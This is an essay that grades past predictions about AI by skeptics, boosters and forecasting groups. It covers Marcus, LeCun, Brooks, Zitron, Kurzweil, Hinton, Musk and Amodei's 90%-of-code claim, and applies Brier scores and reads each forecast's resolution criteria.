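Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a higher bar by requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

By 1911 much of the material for general relativity was available. Einstein had published special relativity and argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was more than fifty years old. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, but the finished theory gives about 1.75.

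These figures allow a clear resolution criterion. The system would have to produce the equations of the theory, account for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and predict that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The last requirement is especially useful because the training texts would contain the wrong answer.

The organizers would still have to keep later material out of the training text. A scan of a book from 1905 may include a preface from 1950, and a single mention of curved spacetime would spoil the test. They would also have to fix the prompt in advance, since asking for a theory in which gravity is geometry gives away the central idea. Even then, a failure might mean only that the system had too little training text. In 2025 researchers in Zurich trained a language model on 80 billion tokens of text from before 1913, about 1/250 of LeCun's figure for a typical large model today.

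A pass would be very hard to explain as interpolation or contamination, though it would not show that the system could drive a car or run a shop. A system that failed could still qualify as Legg's Minimal AGI, because almost nobody alive in 1911 could have derived the theory either.

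## How skeptics' forecasts have held up

Hassabis's test would be easy to grade because the answer is a set of equations and numbers. Most forecasts about AI are less precise. To grade one, you need a date, a resolution criterion, a probability and a baseline, such as a prediction market's odds or the assumption that next year will look like this one.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose a skeptic had made the three forecasts below. The probabilities are invented, except for the 24% chance of no GPT-5 in 2024, which comes from a prediction market in January of that year.

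| Forecast | Skeptic | Baseline | True? | Skeptic's penalty | Baseline's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2025 | 98% | 97% | Yes | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| No GPT-5 in 2024 | 80% | 24% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.578 |
| OpenAI's valuation falls in 2025 | 60% | 30% | No | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.133 | 0.223 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The skeptic beats the baseline, but only because of the forecast about GPT-5. The forecast about AGI adds almost nothing to the skeptic's lead, since nearly everyone expected the same. A skeptic can also repeat that forecast every January. If AGI arrived in the twentieth year, 19 of the 20 forecasts would have been right, but the wrong one would have mattered most.

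Vague forecasts are hard to grade. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state invented facts with confidence. The forecast "hallucinations will continue" is true whether a model invents one fact in ten or one in ten thousand, so honest graders can disagree about whether it meant anything.

Skeptics have made forecasts about capability (what a system can do at all), reliability (how often it gets things right), business (who will buy AI and who will profit) and dates. If a model solves a problem in nine attempts out of ten, a skeptic who said it never would was wrong, but the result supports a skeptic who said it could not be trusted.

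### Dreyfus on chess

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus replied in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He added that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known programs.

Dreyfus's two statements about chess described the programs of the time. Other people turned them into a prediction that no computer would ever play good chess, which Dreyfus denied making. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, and lost. The loss showed that his description was out of date after two years, but not that he had made a wrong forecast.

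Dreyfus's explanation did imply a forecast, though. He thought that programs would not get far without strong players' ability to notice at once which part of the board matters. A program has to count out moves instead, and the number of positions grows exponentially with each move ahead. Deep Blue still became good enough to beat Kasparov, mainly by counting out moves much faster than earlier programs. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's date, which was 30 years too early, but he underestimated how far search could go.

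### Marcus and the wall

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" from scaling, and that deep learning works best where rough results are good enough and little is at stake. The title sounds like a stronger forecast, that progress would stop. Read that way, it failed within a year or so, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

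In a review published around New Year 2025, Marcus says he forecast that pure scaling "would eventually start to run out", and that remarks by industry insiders in late 2024 appear to have confirmed this. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. The remark about rough results, which is a claim about reliability, has held up better, because developers still cannot guarantee that a language model won't output fabricated information.

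His more specific claims about capability held up poorly. In 2020 he published a list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong, then a second list that GPT-3 got wrong, and in each case the next major model answered most of them correctly. In early 2025 he posted mistakes that the free version of ChatGPT made in a table of American states, but OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model, o1, that could produce the table without them. His examples accurately reported the errors of particular models, but they were a poor guide to what the next model would do and, in 2025, to what a model already on sale could do.

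### Seven predictions for 2024

On March 10, 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. In his review he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception because of OpenAI's o3. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI, to criticize them. Habryka gave each a score from 0 to 1:

| Prediction | Score | Habryka's main reason |
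|---|---|---|
| "7-10 GPT-4 level models" | 0.35 | There were more than 20, judged by the computing used to train them |
| "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| "Price wars" | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| "Very little moat for anyone" | 0.8 | Advantages looked weak, but the same companies stayed ahead |
| "No robust solution to hallucinations" | 1 | Nobody found one |
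| "Modest lasting corporate adoption" | 0 | Businesses were taking up AI exceptionally fast |
| "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways" | 0.1 | Nvidia's profits were enormous |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought 4 would also be defensible but 5 would be a stretch. Marcus called the critique uncharitable. He said he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everyone thought it was imminent, and that companies trying AI out is not the same as adopting it.

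Marcus has the better case on GPT-5. The market's odds show that he was taking a risk, and he was right about the release date, since OpenAI did not release a model by that name until August 2025. But he also made a claim about capability in the same prediction, which began "No massive advance". That claim is hard to defend given o3's results in December 2024, including the jump on ARC-AGI-1.

The dispute over profits is about definitions. Marcus's review excludes hardware companies, but his original list did not exclude them. The phrase "split 7-10 ways" suggests that he meant companies that build models. If so, he was largely right, since most of them lost money. Adding a phrase such as "among companies that train their own models" would have prevented the argument.

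### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, sorted them by confidence, and at the end of the year counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. That count seems fair, but most of them were predictions that things would stay as they were. They included continuing copyright lawsuits, safety institutes with little legal authority, and the replacement of less than 10% of the workforce by AI. Four were about reliability, and none of these had a threshold. Marcus predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would continue, and that agents would be "far from reliable" except perhaps in very narrow uses.

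Marcus gave no percentages for the 17 high-confidence predictions. If "high confidence" meant 95%, his Brier score on them would be 0.055. Someone who assumed that little changes in a year and gave each prediction a 90% chance would have scored 0.057.

Gary Marcus's most informative prediction was that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. It included a number and a date, and Brundage was an informed opponent who expected fast progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded the prediction as correct. She judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the ten.

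The count of 16 leaves out eight less confident predictions. In one, Marcus suggested that investors might well begin to value the big AI companies less highly in 2025. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. Marcus had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he was unsure that OpenAI would get another big funding round. Forecasters normally do worse on less confident predictions, and he deserves credit for separating his. But the score of 16 out of 17 doesn't reflect his poor record on investors.

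### The list for 2026

With less than a month of 2026 left, most of his next list of predictions can be judged provisionally. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. For 2026, that is right by his own definition of AGI but wrong by Forrester's. He also doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but in September the heads of some of the industry's largest companies did.

Marcus expected humanoid robots for the home to be "all demo and very little product", which looks right so far. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use comes close to 1% of a person's productivity. Brooks is a fellow skeptic and was not talking only about homes, so sales figures would be better evidence. Marcus also forecast that work on world models and on combinations of neural networks with symbolic programs would "escalate", which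 was a safe prediction given the money investors put into LeCun's start-up.

Marcus's boldest prediction was that people would come to see 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. On November 5, 2026, he wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the market's loss at $2.5 trillion (Marcus, 2026). The fall supports his general view that investors had overvalued AI. It fits his date less well, because the bubble would have lasted most of a year past its supposed peak. But he had written that valuations "may go up before they fall", so even a long rise in 2026 would not have contradicted his prediction.

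A different bet shows how to make such a forecast precise. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, from 2025, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) staked $25,000 against one. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Remmelt only if the chance of a crash is above one in six. They agreed that a crash requires at least two of three conditions: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Falling share prices alone would not count. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $51 billion in one quarter of late 2025, so it would have to drop by more than 80% to meet the threshold.

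### The bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the most carefully specified test of Marcus's views. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within hours |
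| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| Exceptional | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

The loser gives money to a charity that the winner chooses: $20,000 if Brundage loses, or $2,000 if Marcus does. At these stakes, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus only needs to think that Brundage's chance is below 91% to find the bet worth taking, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Soon after they announced the bet, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

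The terms also suit Marcus because AI has to pass at least one of the three tasks that call for a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery; passing the other seven is not enough. He could therefore win even if AI became excellent at following films, understanding novels and writing legal briefs, the abilities his skepticism is mostly about. On related questions, Metaculus showed a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030, and a 96% chance that it would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks by then.

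Several tasks also test reliability as much as capability. A later clarification of the proof task requires success on all 20 papers. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only about 36% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would pass about 82% of the time.

On September 2, 2026, the day before Astra's release, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is a stricter count than the bet requires. Under the bet's terms, the judges will decide whether a task is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They are not supposed to fail AI on a task just because nobody has tried it.

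By that standard the count is probably above zero now. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that AI can do the video game task. The Lean versions of the Riemann and invariant subspace proofs suggest that the proof task is within reach, although the bet is about other people's papers. Claude's work on the invariant subspace problem may also be relevant to the discovery task, since humans contributed mostly after the proof. The judges have broad discretion to decide whether that work is "paradigm-shifting" and "Nobel-caliber", and the bet may depend on this task.

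### 2,218 claims graded by language models

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by Dave Goldblatt, is the largest attempt to grade Marcus's claims. Its dataset, on GitHub, covers 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022 and contains 2,218 claims with verdicts as of March 2, 2026. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims, and no person checked the verdicts.

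In a discussion on frontpage, Goldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations came out as supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble came out as contradicted. He called Marcus's specific technical criticisms sharp and said the evidence went most strongly against the "hitting a wall" claims, which Marcus made more often even as contradictions accumulated. This pattern is plausible and fits the smaller lists.

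The percentages mean little. Goldblatt conceded that Claude stored the main set of verdicts without reasons or sources. One commenter found that the "supported" claims included the statement that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Many other "supported" claims describe the present, so they are not forecasts. The dataset also counts each claim separately, so a writer who repeats one correct point in 50 posts can get 50 correct verdicts. A better version would merge repeated claims, keep only forecasts with dates, and have people who disagree about Marcus grade a random sample.

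### What LeCun said text could never teach

LeCun has made some unusually clear predictions about AI capabilities. On the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that even a text-trained model as advanced as "GPT-5000" is "never going to learn about this".

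LeCun's forecast was specific enough to test, and it failed. By early 2023, ChatGPT could answer the question. His defenders can argue that widespread online discussion of his remark had put the answer into text. But models also handle versions with other objects and surfaces, which memorizing one example would not explain. Either text contains the information, or a model can infer it from related sentences about trays, carts and tablecloths.

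In 2023 LeCun posed a harder puzzle about seven gears in a ring, each meshing with the gears on either side. He asked which way gear 7 turns if someone turns gear 3 clockwise. None of the gears can move, because meshed gears turn in opposite directions and directions cannot alternate all the way around a ring with an odd number of gears. GPT-4 answered correctly when the prompt warned that LeCun doubted it could. This is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone, because GPT-4 had also trained on images, and the warning may have hinted that the question was a trick.

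These failures show that his intuitions about what text leaves out were wrong in the cases he picked himself, though they don't settle his larger claim about the limits of text. Later, in January 2025, he predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", meaning the current kind of language model, at least as the central component of an AI system. Grading that forecast in January 2030 will require deciding whether a system that combines a language model with a world model still has the language model at its center.

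### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has done more than most people on either side to make himself accountable. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year and are wrong only if the event happens sooner. Brooks did not attach probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, but the dates make most of the list much easier to grade than Marcus's forecasts.

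Nothing on the market has yet disproved his cautious predictions about what robots will be able to do and when. He predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home would not appear in a laboratory before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030, or as an affordable one before 2035. He expected no robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

Brooks was too pessimistic about taxis. He predicted that it would be 2032 at the earliest before a driverless taxi service in a major American city let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. It sometimes asks passengers to walk a short way, and Brooks has stressed that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His forecast was off by about eight years on an ordinary reading, though it has not yet failed if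 "any point" or "driverless" is read strictly.

Another prediction shows that a date alone does not make a forecast easy to judge. Brooks expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as that next big thing. He was right that something would transform the field in those years. But language models are a form of deep learning, so on a literal reading the forecast has not yet come true. He acknowledged that researchers had already published the design behind these models when he made his list, and that he had not foreseen its importance.

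### Zitron as graded by Luu

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, makes forecasts mostly about business. In 2026, the programmer Dan Luu graded them in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found them almost entirely wrong.

In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's rose 15% and 23% over the same periods, and Microsoft's 17% and 18%. Zitron also said Google's goal of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that its chief executive deserved to lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million users. He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor, which makes AI programming software, but it sold for $60 billion.

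Zitron also made claims about capability. He argued in 2024 that hallucinations were about as rare as they would ever be, which would have kept models at roughly their 2024 level. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". The results of DeepSeek's model a month later, and of Astra since, contradict most of this.

Luu says he has no strong position for or against AI progress, owns AI companies only through index funds and some early-stage investments, and does not work for an AI lab. He had earlier graded a group of well-known futurists and found them mostly wrong too. Still, he calls Zitron's work nonsense, and he was the only human grader. ChatGPT listed the predictions, and Luu then read the posts and removed the unfalsifiable ones. He expects his article to have errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron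 had probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5.

Luu also defends Zitron on one point, against a critic on Reddit who had counted as false a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out of the grading because it was almost certain to be true. Padding a record with such forecasts can hide serious errors. Suppose someone makes 100 of them at 99.99% and all come true, then makes one bold forecast at 99.99% that fails. The Brier score is about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the one bold forecast was wrong.

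According to Luu, Zitron's defenders reply that critics address only a few of his points, that he never said what they attribute to him, or that he is early rather than wrong. The last reply could still be right about a business forecast, since a company can grow for years and then fail. But it requires a new date, and Luu observes that Zitron has attached fewer dates to his predictions over time. The reply doesn't work for the claim that models had stopped improving, because they have since improved.

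### Capability, reliability, business and dates

| Kind of forecast | Where skeptics did well | Where they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Marcus on the ten tasks in 2025 | Dreyfus on search in chess; LeCun on the table; Zitron on the end of progress |
| Reliability | Marcus on hallucinations in 2024 and 2025 | Hard to say, because few of these forecasts had a threshold |
| Business | Marcus on model developers' profits | Marcus on investors; Zitron on Meta, Google and Cursor |
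| Dates | Dreyfus on Simon's deadline; Marcus on GPT-5; Brooks on home robots, so far | Brooks on driverless taxis |

Skeptics did worst when they argued that a machine could not, in principle, do some particular thing, and better when they doubted somebody else's deadline. One explanation is that a deadline can be missed for many reasons, including cost, regulation and delays, and the doubter need not know which, whereas a claim that a method can never do something fails as soon as one system does it. Taylor also points to a selection effect. People who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be the ones who expect a lot from AI, so a skeptic who only answers them will be making easy forecasts.

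Skeptics' good record on reliability is harder to interpret, because a forecast like "hallucinations will continue" would be correct even if hallucinations became a hundred times rarer. A skeptic could have predicted in 2024 that the best model would still invent at least one citation in 20 legal briefs at the end of 2026, and anyone could now test that. Skeptics were also not the only ones to underestimate AI's capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and AI experts had also expected slower progress over the previous 18 months.

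## How boosters' and forecasting groups' predictions have held up

The same grading rules apply to boosters and skeptics. Boosters' misses are easier to spot, though, because boosters usually predict a striking event by a near date, while skeptics often predict that little will change.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Herbert Simon's prediction about chess was one of four in a 1957 talk that he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the list. They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. By then, most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

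The chess prediction came true 30 years after its deadline. Whether the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important, but a good candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s that a program called EQP settled in 1996. The other two predictions have no clear test. In an email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, but he did not explain how he had graded them (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Ignoring the ten-year limit removes the boldest part of each forecast.

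Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for this forecast, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. This makes the forecast less extreme about jobs, but machines did not have the predicted abilities by either 1980 or 1985.

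In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction had failed by 1997 at the latest. A more famous remark attributed to him in 1970, about a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, is poor evidence against him. Minsky denied having said it, and the Life magazine article that quoted him also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

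### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 of them entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in all. Luu (2022) put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% accuracy figures cover different predictions. Kurzweil graded the whole set from his book, while Luu graded a Wikipedia list cited in an article that repeated the 86% figure. Luu has since described the 7% as the accuracy of the exact predictions behind the 86% claim, but his earlier post does not show this.

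The graders also applied very different standards. Kurzweil counted iPods worn as pins as fulfilling his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and cameras and music players as fulfilling his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. Luu requires a prediction to be true as written. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* fell between Kurzweil and Luu, and the write-up calls him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

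IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes a good test for a loose reading of a forecast, which is whether that reading was already true when the forecast was made. If it was, the forecaster deserves little credit. In 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that small devices would replace some desktop machines, much of his audience already had such devices in their pockets.

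Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were both bold and right. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His long-standing date of 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test no longer seems extravagant. He did far worse when he applied the same exponential reasoning to medicine. In 2001 he expected that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that US life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years a year.

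### Hinton on radiologists and Musk on cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still depend on radiologists. American radiology training programs offered a record number of places in 2025.

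Hinton was right that software would become useful for reading scans. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists who used it found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with 44% fewer readings. But radiologists also choose scans, carry out procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the broader claim.

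Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in December 2015 that its cars would drive themselves completely in about two years. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, four years after Musk's 2020 date. That supports his forecast only if it was about driverless taxis in general, but he predicted a million Teslas, and even Waymo's fleet is far smaller than that.

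In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year, but he gave no test for "smarter". The forecast failed on any demanding reading, because at the end of 2025 no system could do even five of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

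When asked about jobs at an event on March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript. That put the deadline for 90% at September 10, 2025, at the latest. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. Because he said "may", the second forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong.

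Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but then spoke of "the world". Many people, including Fore (2025) in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean everyone's code. On that reading he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found after six months that the industry had not reached the share he predicted, though it also noted that the share is hard to measure. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the prediction, and Claude's answer began with a grade of F.

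The most careful grading is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by an AI safety group about seven months after the prediction. It reads the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and distinguishes several ways of counting:

| Code counted | Estimated AI share in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Unknown, but well below 90% | Wrong |
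| Code merged into Anthropic's shared code bases | About 50% | Wrong |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Right, but for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly right |

Most people mean merged code when they talk about the code an engineer has written, so the second row is the fairest test of the charitable reading. Amodei claimed more in October 2025, when he told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood criticizes him for not clearly correcting his first statement, since newspapers repeated it.

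The share then rose quickly. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT used this figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). So if Amodei meant merged code at Anthropic, what he predicted happened between one month and about a year after his deadline.

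Even the broadest reading may have come true soon afterwards. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the prediction, which had been saved for a year in the expectation that it would look silly, and guesses that AI probably was generating 90% or more of new lines of code by then.

Redwood estimates that Amodei's words implied about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. It also estimates that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit. That means Redwood would have given slightly more than twice the probability, or just over 70%, to the miss that occurred, so Amodei's error was modest by this measure.

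A correct forecast would also have shown less about productivity than it seemed to. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week, and AI adds 9,000 lines of scripts that hardly anyone uses. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer gets little more done. Redwood guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic has also made a much larger prediction, "powerful AI" by early 2027, which can be checked within months.

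### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast that year's results. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. They were boosters by most standards, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

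| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
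| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. The last column covers the people who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, so the group judged its own uncertainty fairly accurately.

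The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. The OSWorld comparison is also rough, because the test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July.

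Revenue was the biggest surprise. Respondents, whom skeptics would call far too optimistic, underestimated the industry's sales by almost half. The starting figure was out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

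### Tournaments, panels and surveys

Other groups did much worse, especially on mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached on several other tests, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts each time.

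In 2025 the institute began surveying a new panel of experts regularly. The median member gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The seven Millennium Prize problems are famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. AI did so in 2026. One early success does not refute a 20% forecast, but it continues the pattern from the tournament.

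Just before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters expected a proof in 2035, which was even further off. As late as July 2026, according to Mowshowitz, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. Some had probably not updated their answers for months, so an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier. After the proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks they rose too much, as forecasts for FrontierMath had after o3.

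Surveys of AI researchers show that long-range forecasts are unstable. In the largest series, researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Events in that year, above all the release of ChatGPT, evidently surprised many of the people who build these systems.

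*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, has so far erred in the other direction. It has AI surpassing the best human programmers in early 2027 and becoming far better than people at everything by the end of that year. The forecasters expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year. In grading their 2025 predictions, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Most of the events they had described were on schedule. The scenario was also faster than some of them expected, including Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031. The most important forecasts concern 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

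### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed prediction by each of 29 people, from Turing to Amodei. The compilers chose only failures, so the list cannot show how often such predictions fail. If 1,000 people each made one forecast and 900 were right, the 100 wrong forecasts could still fill a list of this length three times. Keenable states that the list is not a census. It also includes a forecast by Shane Legg that was explicitly a probability, and a single outcome cannot refute a probability unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

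Larger collections of forecasts also have selection bias, though it is less obvious. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasts, suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser examined one collection of 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: a few of the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews.

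Most researchers did not share the optimism of the famous quotations. In 1972, five years after Minsky's forecast, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a survey about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 42% said it would take more than 50.

In the best-known study of older forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to single dates and tested two popular jokes. The joke that people predict AI just in time to save them from death turned out to be false, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The joke that AI is always about 20 years away had some support, because about a third of the predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead.

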